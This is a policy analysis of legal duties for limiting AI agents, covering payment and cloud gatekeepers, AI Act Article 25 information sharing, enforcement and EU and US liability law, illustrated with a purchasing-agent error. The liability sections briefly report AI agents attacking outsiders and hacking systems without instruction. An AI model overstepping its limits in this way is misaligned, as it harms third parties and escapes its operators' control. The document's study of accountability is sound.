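An agent can hold cryptocurrency and send it without a bank. This is a serious weakness in relying on banks to limit payments between criminals, or purchases of digital services by one agent from another. It matters less for purchases from wholesalers, because few of them accept cryptocurrency. A fraudster who wants ordinary money usually has to use an exchange, and the EU and the US require exchanges to identify their customers. Any duty on banks concerning agents should therefore also apply to exchanges.

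Computing is easier to move. A fraudster can rent a server from a foreign host that doesn't vet its customers, and a good desktop computer can run a modest open-weight model. The November chip rule applies to foreign data centres because the US controls the chips they want to use, but an ordinary server that sends requests to somebody else's model contains no such chips. Duties on cloud providers would therefore make large operations harder to hide but would not stop small ones.

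These duties can still be useful. The poker companies' disguised payments show that determined wrongdoers will look for ways around them, but also that evasion can be expensive and leave evidence for prosecutors. Regulating banks and hosts should therefore make large-scale misuse more expensive, though it won't keep every agent within its task.

### The duties that fit

Payment firms and cloud providers can reasonably be required to identify their customers. A bank that lets agents use accounts should give each agent its own login, linked to a verified customer, so that the customer can revoke the agent's access without changing her password. Hong reports that Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard for agents to identify themselves and obtain a customer's permission. A bank could accept any standard that met published security requirements. Cloud providers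 should verify the identity and ultimate owners of customers who rent many machines, but a student renting one small server shouldn't have to send a passport.

Each company should also have to stop an agent when the verified account holder asks. Regulators may need a similar power, with safeguards against misuse. A bank would cancel the agent's card or login and any pending payments. A cloud provider would suspend only the machine the customer names, since closing the whole account could stop unrelated work. Each company needs a contact who is available at night, because agents also run then.

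This duty provides a sensible point for shifting losses to the bank. Suppose the retailer reports a faulty agent at 9:00 and the law gives the bank fifteen minutes to act. If the bank lets the agent spend another €3,000 at 9:40, the bank should bear that loss, whatever its terms say. Losses from before 9:00 would normally stay with the retailer, unless the bank had ignored a limit the retailer set or another rule required a refund. A simple receipt from the bank would replace Wells Fargo's requirement to keep proof of withdrawal.

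If a cloud provider stops an agent by deleting its machine, it may also erase the files and records that show what the agent did. Suspending the machine and keeping a copy of its disk for, say, 90 days preserves this evidence without requiring the provider to read it. Banks already keep payment records for years, so they would mainly need to add which agent made each payment and when that agent's permission began and ended.

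Sharing the cost of fraud between the sending and receiving firms would also work when criminals deceive an agent, provided the law defines what counts as deceiving one. It would work much less well for ordinary mistakes. The wholesaler's bank did nothing wrong by accepting €14,400 for candles, and no check on the wholesaler would have revealed the error.

Payment firms and cloud providers should not have to decide whether an agent is keeping to its task, because they lack the information to do so. Holding them strictly liable for everything an agent buys or does would also be a mistake, for the reasons Hamdani gave about gatekeepers that can't tell their customers apart.

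## Sharing information and technical access between companies

A company can have a legal duty to limit an agent without having the information or controls to do it. For example, a retailer that tells an agent meant only for purchasing to rank job applicants takes on a provider's duties. But the agent platform wrote the software and the model developer tested the model, while the retailer has access only to a settings page.

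### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across so many companies that none of them sees the whole risk or answers for it. The term is older than AI agents, and their work cites a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on accountability in a computerised society.

They accept that the AI Act recognises the problem by giving each role its own duties, but they object that it expects companies to manage risks using whatever their suppliers tell them, which may come too late or be too general to help. For example, designing a high-risk agent for human oversight takes detailed knowledge of the model, which the Act's disclosure rules don't guarantee. Even good information may not be enough, because a company also needs the technical means to monitor and override an agent.

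This is an analysis of the law's wording. The high-risk duties have not begun, so nobody knows how often the gap will cause harm. One assessment of a real system gives the argument some support. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe examining a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation with an external auditor. They argue that separating provider from deployer creates "structurally imposed black boxes", which hide how the software, its users and the people it affects influence one another. They therefore mapped the vendor's system and the employer's hiring process together. But the paper mainly evaluates the mapping method, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the separation causes.

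The problem is also less serious for some limits. The retailer can cap spending on its card without knowing anything about the model, but it can't sensibly choose tasks for an agent whose weaknesses nobody has explained, or stop an agent whose platform has no stop control.

### What the first provider owes the next

Under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, when a new company becomes the provider of an AI system, the first provider loses that role for that system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the European Commission's text of the article, specifies what this includes. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations.

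Suppose the retailer removes human review from the credit version of its agent and becomes the provider. Where relevant, the platform must then give it:

- Technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations. This might explain how the agent judges creditworthiness and how accurate it is for different age groups.
- Known limitations and failure modes. The platform might know that the agent underrates customers who have recently moved house.
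- Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. A test account in which the retailer could run 1,000 invented applications would probably be enough, without the platform's source code.

The second duty covers only "known" failures, so a platform that has never looked for failures has none to disclose. The platform had a duty to test the credit version, which was high-risk from the start, but no duty to test the ordinary purchasing agent or write technical documentation for it. If a customer turns that agent into a high-risk system, the platform may have little to hand over.

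The first provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. As worded, the exception covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the platform that sells the credit version cannot use it. It is very useful to the seller of a general-purpose agent. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses keeps such an agent out of the high-risk class, and the same exclusion also frees the seller from helping a customer who ignores it. The retailer that ranks applicants despite the exclusion takes on all the provider's duties, but has no right under Article 25(2) to the documents, the list of failures or the test account.

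The exception is reasonable in that a platform that never wanted recruitment customers shouldn't have to pay for their compliance, and generous help might encourage the forbidden use. But the job applicants did nothing wrong, and they are worse off if the retailer knows less about the agent. A narrower exception would release the platform from supplying documentation and test access but still require it to disclose known failures and provide a working stop control, neither of which would be much of a burden.

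### Written agreements with suppliers

A new provider also depends on companies that were never the system's provider, such as the model developer and the suppliers of tools. Article 25(4) applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act, but they have considerable freedom over the agreement's contents.

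Article 25(4) exempts anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence, so a volunteer who publishes a connector this way doesn't have to sign a written agreement. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of an open-weight model without systemic risk needn't write documentation for companies that build on the model, provided its licence qualifies. Yet Article 25(4) appears to require that developer to have a written agreement with every provider that uses the model in a high-risk system, including those that downloaded it anonymously.

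Services that an agent finds for itself cause a similar difficulty, because nobody could sign an agreement with every website an agent might consult. While ranking applicants, for example, an agent might search the web for how a foreign university grades its students. CERRE points out that the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service, because the agent connects to it only while running. The service may be free to use, but it is usually not open-source, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

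CERRE would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information from other suppliers would pass along the chain, from the model developer to the platform and from the platform to the retailer. Suppose 200 companies build high-risk agents on one platform, which itself uses six suppliers. If each company needed an agreement with the platform and all six suppliers, there would be 1,400 agreements, compared with 206 if information passed along the chain.

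Passing information along the chain saves a lot, but some of it can get lost or softened on the way. A platform that wants to sell its agent has a reason to shorten the developer's list of failure modes. CERRE acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, and asks for guidance. If regulators adopt this approach, they should require each company to pass on failure modes and notices of changes in full.

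CERRE would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses of their products, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. For example, a supplier that advertised its tool to recruiters could not rely on a disclaimer. Article 25(2) would be fairer if it included the same condition.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. It had not done so when Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues examined the question in November in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The sentence that authorises the terms mentions tools, services, components and processes but not AI models, although a model arguably counts as a component. The terms would save willing companies some legal fees, but a supplier with a strong market position could decline to use them.

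### What model developers owe the companies that build on them

Model developers also have a duty to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build systems on them. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information they must provide, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input and output formats, and the origin of its training data. The list also covers how the model interacts with outside software, which matters for agents. It does not include failure modes, test results, logs or advance notice of changes, though the general duty to explain limitations may require some of these.

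Punzi and colleagues explain that the list of documentation for companies is a strict subset of what the AI Office and national authorities can request, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. A regulator could therefore obtain test results showing that a model confuses units with cartons, while the agent platform, which could add a check for that mistake, has no express right to see them.

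Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have promised somewhat more. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires them to answer system providers' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. An agent that places 20 orders a day would place another 280 in that time. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories and note that Meta did not sign. A platform that builds on a non-signatory's model can still rely on the Act, but not on the code's deadline.

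A company can also investigate a model itself if the developer publishes enough of it. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for companies that build recruitment systems on other firms' models. They suggest evidence for each answer, including some kinds only for open models, such as internal tests of whether an update has made the model worse. An open-weight model may come with less documentation but offer better technical access. This could suit an agent platform with engineers, though not a shop without them.

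### What the companies behind the candle agent need

Article 25's sharing duties apply to high-risk systems, so they don't cover the candle agent. The table lists what the companies involved would need from one another to keep the agent within its limits.

| Bound | What the retailer needs | What the agent platform needs | What other companies need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent's known failure modes in plain language, such as confusing units with cartons; notice before the model changes | The task in writing from the retailer; failure modes, test results and notice of updates from the model developer | Model developer: reports of failures, without customers' names |
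| Tools and permissions | A current list of the systems the agent can reach and what it can do in each | The exact meaning of each field from the tool supplier, and notice if it changes | Wholesaler: proof of which agent is ordering and for whom |
| Spending | A log of every order and the amount left in the budget | The cap from the retailer; approved, declined and final amounts from the bank | Bank: the retailer's cap and the agent's own login |
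| Running time | An alert before the agent reaches its limit | The time limit from the retailer; usage figures from the model developer | Cloud provider: a contact to call about unusual activity |
| Stopping | A stop control that it has tried, and a list of actions still in progress | Confirmation from the bank and wholesaler of what they have cancelled | Bank and cloud provider: a verified request naming the agent |

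Most of these items are short messages or settings, and no company needs all of them. The developer, for example, can learn about carton errors without knowing which shop made them.

The stop control needs to block orders already waiting in the connector as well as stop the agent. Suppose the retailer stops the agent at 9:00, when three orders are waiting. The platform ends the agent's loop, but the connector still sends the orders at 9:05. The retailer can discover this problem by trying the control with a test order before it gives the agent any money. It should repeat the test whenever the platform changes the connector.

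### Where contracts fall short

The companies could, in principle, agree on all of this by contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends contract terms on known limitations, testing, audits, model updates, incident notices, records and help when the contract ends. It says a contract can divide tasks, liability and rights to information, but can't change the role the Act gives a company. The retailer would therefore still be the provider even if a platform promised to do all the retailer's paperwork.

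A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but no supplier will rewrite a contract for a shop that pays €600 a year. Punzi and colleagues observe that model developers have the bargaining power and most of the expertise and testing resources, so a smaller company may not even know what to ask for. CERRE is more hopeful because it expects companies that build high-risk systems to prefer suppliers that help them comply. But it accepts that unequal power limits what contracts can achieve, and that voluntary cooperation may fail in a serious incident, when it is most needed.

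The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public bodies contract terms for buying AI, although the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the revision barely changed the clauses' substance. For instance, the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity gained only a cross-reference to the AI Act, so a buyer that copied it would still have to work out how accurate the system should be.

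Suppliers also have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of a model's failures could help attackers and competitors. The Act protects trade secrets in Article 25(5), but that provision appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, although paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, and it omits paragraph 4, which covers written agreements. CERRE relies on the Act's preamble for the same protection.

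CERRE suggests publishing harmless information, sharing more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The last route could work for proof that a safeguard exists, but it is much less suitable for information about failure modes, because a regulator that knows about carton errors can't set the retailer's cap. CERRE also notes that the Act provides no separate legal basis for sending the information to a regulator rather than to the provider.

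#### Indemnities

An indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses, can make matters worse if the company that bears the losses can't prevent them. Suppose the platform could add a check on units for €2 per customer a year, which would save each customer €50 in expected losses. If the contract makes the retailer indemnify the platform for everything the agent does, the platform gains little by adding the check. The retailer would willingly pay the €2, but it can't change the platform's software. If the platform fully indemnifies the retailer instead, the retailer has less reason to set a cap.

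An indemnity works better if the company in control pays, which means the platform if its cap fails and the retailer if it never set one. But suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees. The retailer that pays €600 a year could then recover at most €600 of a €14,400 mistake, apart from any liability that the law doesn't let a contract remove. Ready-made clauses may also address a different risk. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a set of samples from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), includes an indemnity for intellectual property infringement, which wouldn't cover an order of unwanted candles.

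#### Silent model updates

A developer can change a model without renaming it or telling anyone. Suppose an update cuts the model's error rate across all customers from 2% to 1% of tasks, but makes it confuse units with cartons in one order in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The developer sees an improvement, but a retailer with 600 orders a month goes from one such error every month or two to about six a month, even though its settings haven't changed.

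The code of practice requires signatories to update their documentation when a model changes, but not to warn each customer beforehand. CERRE argues that suppliers should announce such changes without being asked, because a customer can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. For agents that handle money, a sensible contract term would give the platform 30 days' notice and let it keep the old version until the new one passes the platform's tests. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with same-day notice. Running two versions costs the developer money, so the right to keep the old one should expire after a few months.

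### Compulsory terms, common logs and shared incident reports

Legislators could make some of these terms compulsory. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* cites EU financial rules as a precedent for written responsibilities, access rights, controls on subcontracting and exit arrangements with important technology suppliers. Compulsory terms would give the candle retailer, before anything goes wrong, what only the bank can negotiate today. They should be few, because a long list written for banks would burden small platforms. Disclosure of known failure modes, notice of model changes, access to logs and a working stop control would cover most of what the retailer lacks. Someone would still have to notice a breach, and the terms would do little about a web service that nobody has a contract with.

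A standard format for logs would make breaches easier to notice. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to retain only the logs under its control, and CERRE notes that the provider typically can't see the logs of a supplier whose service it uses over the internet. After the candle order, the model developer would have a record of the text, the platform would have the tool request, the wholesaler would have the order and the bank would have the payment. If all four used the same reference number and recorded the time and the software version, an investigator could match the records in minutes. Without a common reference, the investigator would have to compare times and amounts, which gets difficult when an agent places several similar orders at once.

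Each company could keep its own logs instead of pooling them, and release only the relevant entries after a suspected failure. This would protect the retailer's prices and other customers' data. Logs can't stop a bad order by themselves, but they show which check failed and who could repair it.

Some faults become visible only when someone compares reports from many companies. If 40 platforms each see three carton errors a month, each may dismiss them as bad luck, while a central body with all 120 reports would suspect the model. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already submit under the Act. CERRE suggests an industry database, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity.

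Existing duties would not supply enough reports. Providers of high-risk systems must report and investigate serious incidents, but the candle order would not count as one. Gardhouse and colleagues also find no specific requirement to report an investigation's conclusions. CERRE adds that the Act's incident rules don't oblige other companies in the chain to help, so their cooperation depends on the written agreements under Article 25(4).

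A central body would need reports of smaller failures, on a short standard form that a platform could fill in automatically from its logs. It would also need to warn the companies that can act on a pattern of failures, starting with the model developer and the platforms that use the model. The reports should leave out what each retailer pays its wholesaler, because retailers that exchanged purchase prices could break competition law.

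## Enforcement by regulators and courts

Duties to limit an agent, or to share information another company needs to limit it, achieve little unless regulators or courts enforce them. In July 2026, the EU changed which regulator deals with which company.

### Which supervisor handles which company

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The July amendment also made it the only supervisor of an AI system if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It is also the only supervisor of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is now in this category (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products,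 supervise most other companies.

| Who supplies the agent | Supervisor of the model developer | Supervisor of the agent's provider | Supervisor of a retailer that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform using another company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The model developer itself, or a company in its group | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| The retailer, using another company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

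The second row has exceptions. Even if one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities still oversee systems for critical infrastructure, courts and regulated products, as well as some systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide.

A fault can lie in the model or the system, and which regulator can order a repair depends on who supplies each. Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants marks down people with foreign degrees. If the platform uses another company's model, the national authority can order the platform to change the agent, but it has no power over the model. It can ask the AI Office for information about the model, which the office should supply within 30 days. If the model developer also sold the agent, the AI Office could examine both and order whichever repair worked better. Because the rule covers whole corporate groups, a developer can't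 change its supervisor by moving its agent business into a subsidiary.

This arrangement can be slow. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision may ask the office to act, and the office has four months to agree or explain its refusal. An agent that ranks 300 applicants a month would rank another 1,200 in that time.

The amendment is also unclear about who supervises a customer that becomes a provider. Suppose the retailer rents a purchasing agent from a model developer that prohibits its use in recruitment, and then uses it to rank job applicants. The retailer is now the provider, but the developer built both the model and the system. The rule depends on who developed them, which suggests that the AI Office is responsible. But the rule's stated reason is to supervise companies that make both, and the retailer made neither, which suggests that the national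 authority is responsible, so each supervisor could leave the case to the other.

### Fines, daily penalties and restrictions on access

The largest fines under the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, are for prohibited practices. Fines for breaching most other duties can reach €15 million or 3%, and fines for misleading a regulator can reach €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small businesses. A five-person shop with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for breaching a deployer's duties.

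The July amendment extended the lower cap on fines to companies somewhat above the small-business threshold, except for prohibited practices. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most breaches fell from €15 million to €3 million. The amendment also added the information-sharing duties in Article 25 to the breaches that can lead to a fine. Regulators can now fine a platform that refuses to give a new provider the documents it owes, which helps a retailer that can't afford to sue.

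For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to the system. It can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation. If it finds a breach, it must tell the company its preliminary findings before it makes a decision. It can then order the company to fix the breach by a deadline, impose a fine, or accept binding commitments from the company.

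A company that ignores an order can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a platform that earns €73 million a year, or €200,000 a day, the maximum is €10,000 a day. A daily penalty is better suited to enforcing limits on agents than a single large fine, because the platform can end it by installing the missing control.

The AI Office can also restrict a system's availability, or require the company to withdraw or recall the system, after telling the national authorities concerned. A hosted agent is easy to withdraw because the platform can switch it off for European customers the same day. But this would also cut off every shop that uses the agent safely, and some of them might have no other way to order stock. If the fault is a broken spending cap, it would be better to suspend only the agent's access to payments.

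None of these powers can make a platform cap the candle agent's orders, because the Act doesn't require platforms to do so. Most of the duties that regulators would enforce for high-risk agents don't begin until December 2027.

### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the responsible unit at 36. The New York Times, cited by Uuk, counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit two months later. Both figures leave out other AI Office staff and the national authorities, so they understate how many people enforce the Act. They are still small for a unit that has to understand the most advanced models of several very rich companies.

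Eight think tanks asked the European Commission in an open letter to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The July amendment calls for adequate staff and lets the AI Office recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules. The office receives that money only after a successful case, so it needs investigators first.

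The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

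Enforcing duties on deployers would take far more inspectors than enforcing duties on platforms. If a million businesses used agents and each inspection took half a day, inspecting a quarter of them a year would take 125,000 working days, or about 570 full-time inspectors. A platform's software could do part of this work in seconds by listing the accounts that can spend money without a cap. Regulators could then check a few hundred platforms and visit only the deployers that run their own software.

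Fines also don't compensate the people an agent has harmed. The AI Office's fines go into the EU's general budget. A retailer that wants its €14,400 back, or a customer with a broken wrist, has to rely on contract or liability law.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that did not make clear whether software was a product. The directive makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause, even if they took all reasonable care. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

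Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the supplier's servers. Its manufacturer is the company that developed it, including any provider of an AI system under the AI Act. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product is also a manufacturer. A platform that sells an agent under its own brand therefore can't avoid a claim by sending the injured person to the firm that wrote the code. It can't rely on its contract terms against the victim either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

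The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The model inside an agent is very probably a component, even when the developer runs it on its own servers, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer has built it in. The connector that sends orders to the wholesaler is also a component. A volunteer who publishes a free connector outside any business is exempt, but a platform that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

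A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour, because the directive's preamble says that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An update that substantially changes an agent makes it a new product, so a platform can't keep an agent under the old rules while continuing to make such changes.

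The injured person must normally prove the harm, the defect and the link between them. That is hard for someone who hasn't seen the agent's records, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a legal duty to keep logs. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

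Bounding duties could also help injured people prove their claims in court. If the law required a platform to make its agent stop when a safety sensor fails, and the agent did not stop, an injured person could use that breach to establish a defect without explaining how the model works.

### An expensive order and a broken wrist

Suppose the candle retailer lets another agent run one shop's heating, lights and security shutter. The agent lowers the shutter on a customer in the doorway, breaking her wrist. She pays €2,000 for treatment, loses €5,000 in wages and has to replace a €300 coat.

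The directive covers all of these losses. She can claim from the platform as the agent's manufacturer, and from the model developer if the model was defective. If the shutter should have had a sensor and didn't, she can also claim from its maker. A shutter that closes on a customer during ordinary use may be an obvious malfunction, and if it is, the court will presume a defect.

The retailer is not a manufacturer, so she would have to sue it under national law, usually by proving it was careless. If the retailer had switched off the platform's check for people in the doorway, though, it might have substantially modified the product, which would make it liable as a manufacturer.

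The directive gives the retailer nothing for the candles, because it compensates only people and the retailer is a company. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury or property damage. The 400 cartons are undamaged, and the retailer just has too many. Even if the agent had ruined the candles by turning up the heating, the directive wouldn't cover them, because it excludes property used only for business. The retailer can still sue the platform for breach of contract if the contract promised a working cap and doesn't limit the platform's liability to a small sum.

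The wholesaler whose website failed under the agent's repeated price checks is in a worse position because it has no contract with the platform. A job applicant whom an agent rejected because of her age can't use the directive either, since it also excludes discrimination. She would have to rely on equality law. The new rules are therefore strongest for physical injuries, which purchasing and recruitment agents rarely cause.

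### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these harms. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law and would not have made anyone strictly liable. Where national law allowed, these could have included claims by companies and claims for discrimination or lost money.

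The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made two main changes. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the claimant proved that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did, though the company could have rebutted this presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

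The rejected applicant would have benefited from both changes. The candle retailer would have gained much less. Even if it were easier to link a broken duty to harm, the retailer would still have had to identify a duty that the platform had broken, and no law requires the platform to cap orders.

The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialist and Green members want the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants an AI liability law that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Such a law would cover incidents like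 the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders before the company had released one of the models involved.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendment, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. This is a reasonable argument against more paperwork for companies, but it does not resolve the complaint about compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, points out that a fine can punish a company without paying its victims anything. Síkela's better argument was that the new product rules already cover certain aspects of liability. Those rules cover the customer with the broken wrist, but not the applicant or the wholesaler.

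### Claims against AI companies in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its courts play a larger part in deciding what AI companies owe the public. The most general claim is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against model developers, though many scholars prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for a technology with thousands of uses and accounts better for a model's benefits to other people. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

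Ordinary negligence law would rarely help the candle retailer, because American courts also generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses that the parties could have addressed in their contracts. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make an exception when a model causes financial or emotional harm by acting in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The exception might cover an agent that emptied a stranger's bank account, but it would not cover one that confused cartons with candles, because the same mistake by a person would be incompetence, not serious wrongdoing.

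He also proposes a malfunction rule like the one in product liability law. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, or that clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. This would help claimants who can't find out how the developer trained or tested its model.

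Product liability claims don't always require proof of carelessness, but their reach is uncertain. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, but only where the claims concerned the app's design. It also let her proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. Courts assume at this stage that the claimant's facts are true, so the ruling did not find either company liable. Ramakrishnan also writes that product law has limited reach over models that a developer uses only internally. If that is right, product law would be a poor fit for the July incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

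A case about recruitment software shows how a supplier could be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that Workday supplied to employers, and was rejected every time. He alleged that Workday's software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, which in law means somebody who acts for another person. The court reasoned that employers had delegated part of their traditional job of screening applicants to Workday. In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

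The court had not decided that Workday discriminated against anyone, but its reasoning would apply easily to an agent platform whose software rejects applicants for a retailer. Under the AI Act, if the platform excludes recruitment as a use and the retailer uses it for recruitment anyway, the retailer can become the provider in the platform's place. In an American discrimination case, the court would look more closely at what the platform's software did than at the exclusion.

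Since 1 January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their own conduct didn't cause it, or that another company was at fault. In a lawsuit over an agent's candle order, the platform and the retailer couldn't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but each could argue that the other or the model developer was at fault.

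### The White House and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable for it was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The legal experts Bloomberg consulted doubted that existing law was ready for this. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. According to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, there might be nobody to hold liable even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

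In response, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Hawley–Murphy bill is closer to a bounding duty, since a developer could escape liability by setting sensible limits, but a court would decide whether those limits were reasonable only after an attack. Trahan's draft avoids that dispute, but strict liability is risky for companies that can't tell good customers from bad ones, because it gives them a reason to raise prices and refuse requests. Both proposals focus on developers, which suits hacking much better than overspending because developers can test for hacking.

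### When one of the companies cannot pay

Several companies will often have contributed to the same harm. Suppose an agent injures a passer-by, who loses €100,000. A court finds the agent platform 50% responsible, the deployer 30% and the model developer 20%. The deployer is insolvent and cannot pay any of its €30,000 share.

Under joint liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the three. The company that pays then claims the others' shares from them, which is called contribution. If the victim sues the platform, the platform pays €100,000, recovers €20,000 from the developer and bears the other €80,000, because it can't recover the deployer's €30,000. If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer pays €100,000, recovers €50,000 from the platform and bears the other €50,000, although it was only 20% responsible.

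Some legal systems avoid leaving this to chance by dividing the missing share among the companies that can pay. The platform and the developer were responsible in a ratio of 50 to 20, so the platform pays five sevenths of the €30,000 and the developer pays two sevenths.

Under proportionate liability, each company owes the victim only its own share of the damages. She collects €50,000 from the platform and €20,000 from the developer, and cannot recover the rest.

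| Rule | Platform bears | Developer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, victim sues the platform | €80,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Joint liability, victim sues the developer | €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| Joint liability, missing share divided | €71,429 | €28,571 | €0 |
| Proportionate liability | €50,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |

Legislators can also mix the rules. California applies joint liability to financial losses such as medical bills, and proportionate liability to pain and suffering. If €60,000 of the harm were medical bills and €40,000 pain and suffering, the platform and developer would cover the deployer's €18,000 share of the bills, but the victim would lose the deployer's €12,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering.

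Europe's new product rules make manufacturers of a product and its components jointly liable. However, according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, a contract can limit the final manufacturer's right to claim a share from a small or very small maker of a software component. If the 20% share belonged to a small connector firm with such a contract, instead of the model developer, the platform would bear the whole €100,000. This protects small suppliers, and the platform could at least have considered the risk when it signed.

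The main objection to joint liability is that it can ruin a company that did little wrong. It also gives rich companies a reason to refuse poor customers. For example, a platform that may have to pay its deployers' shares of the damages could turn away small shops or demand a deposit that only large ones can afford.

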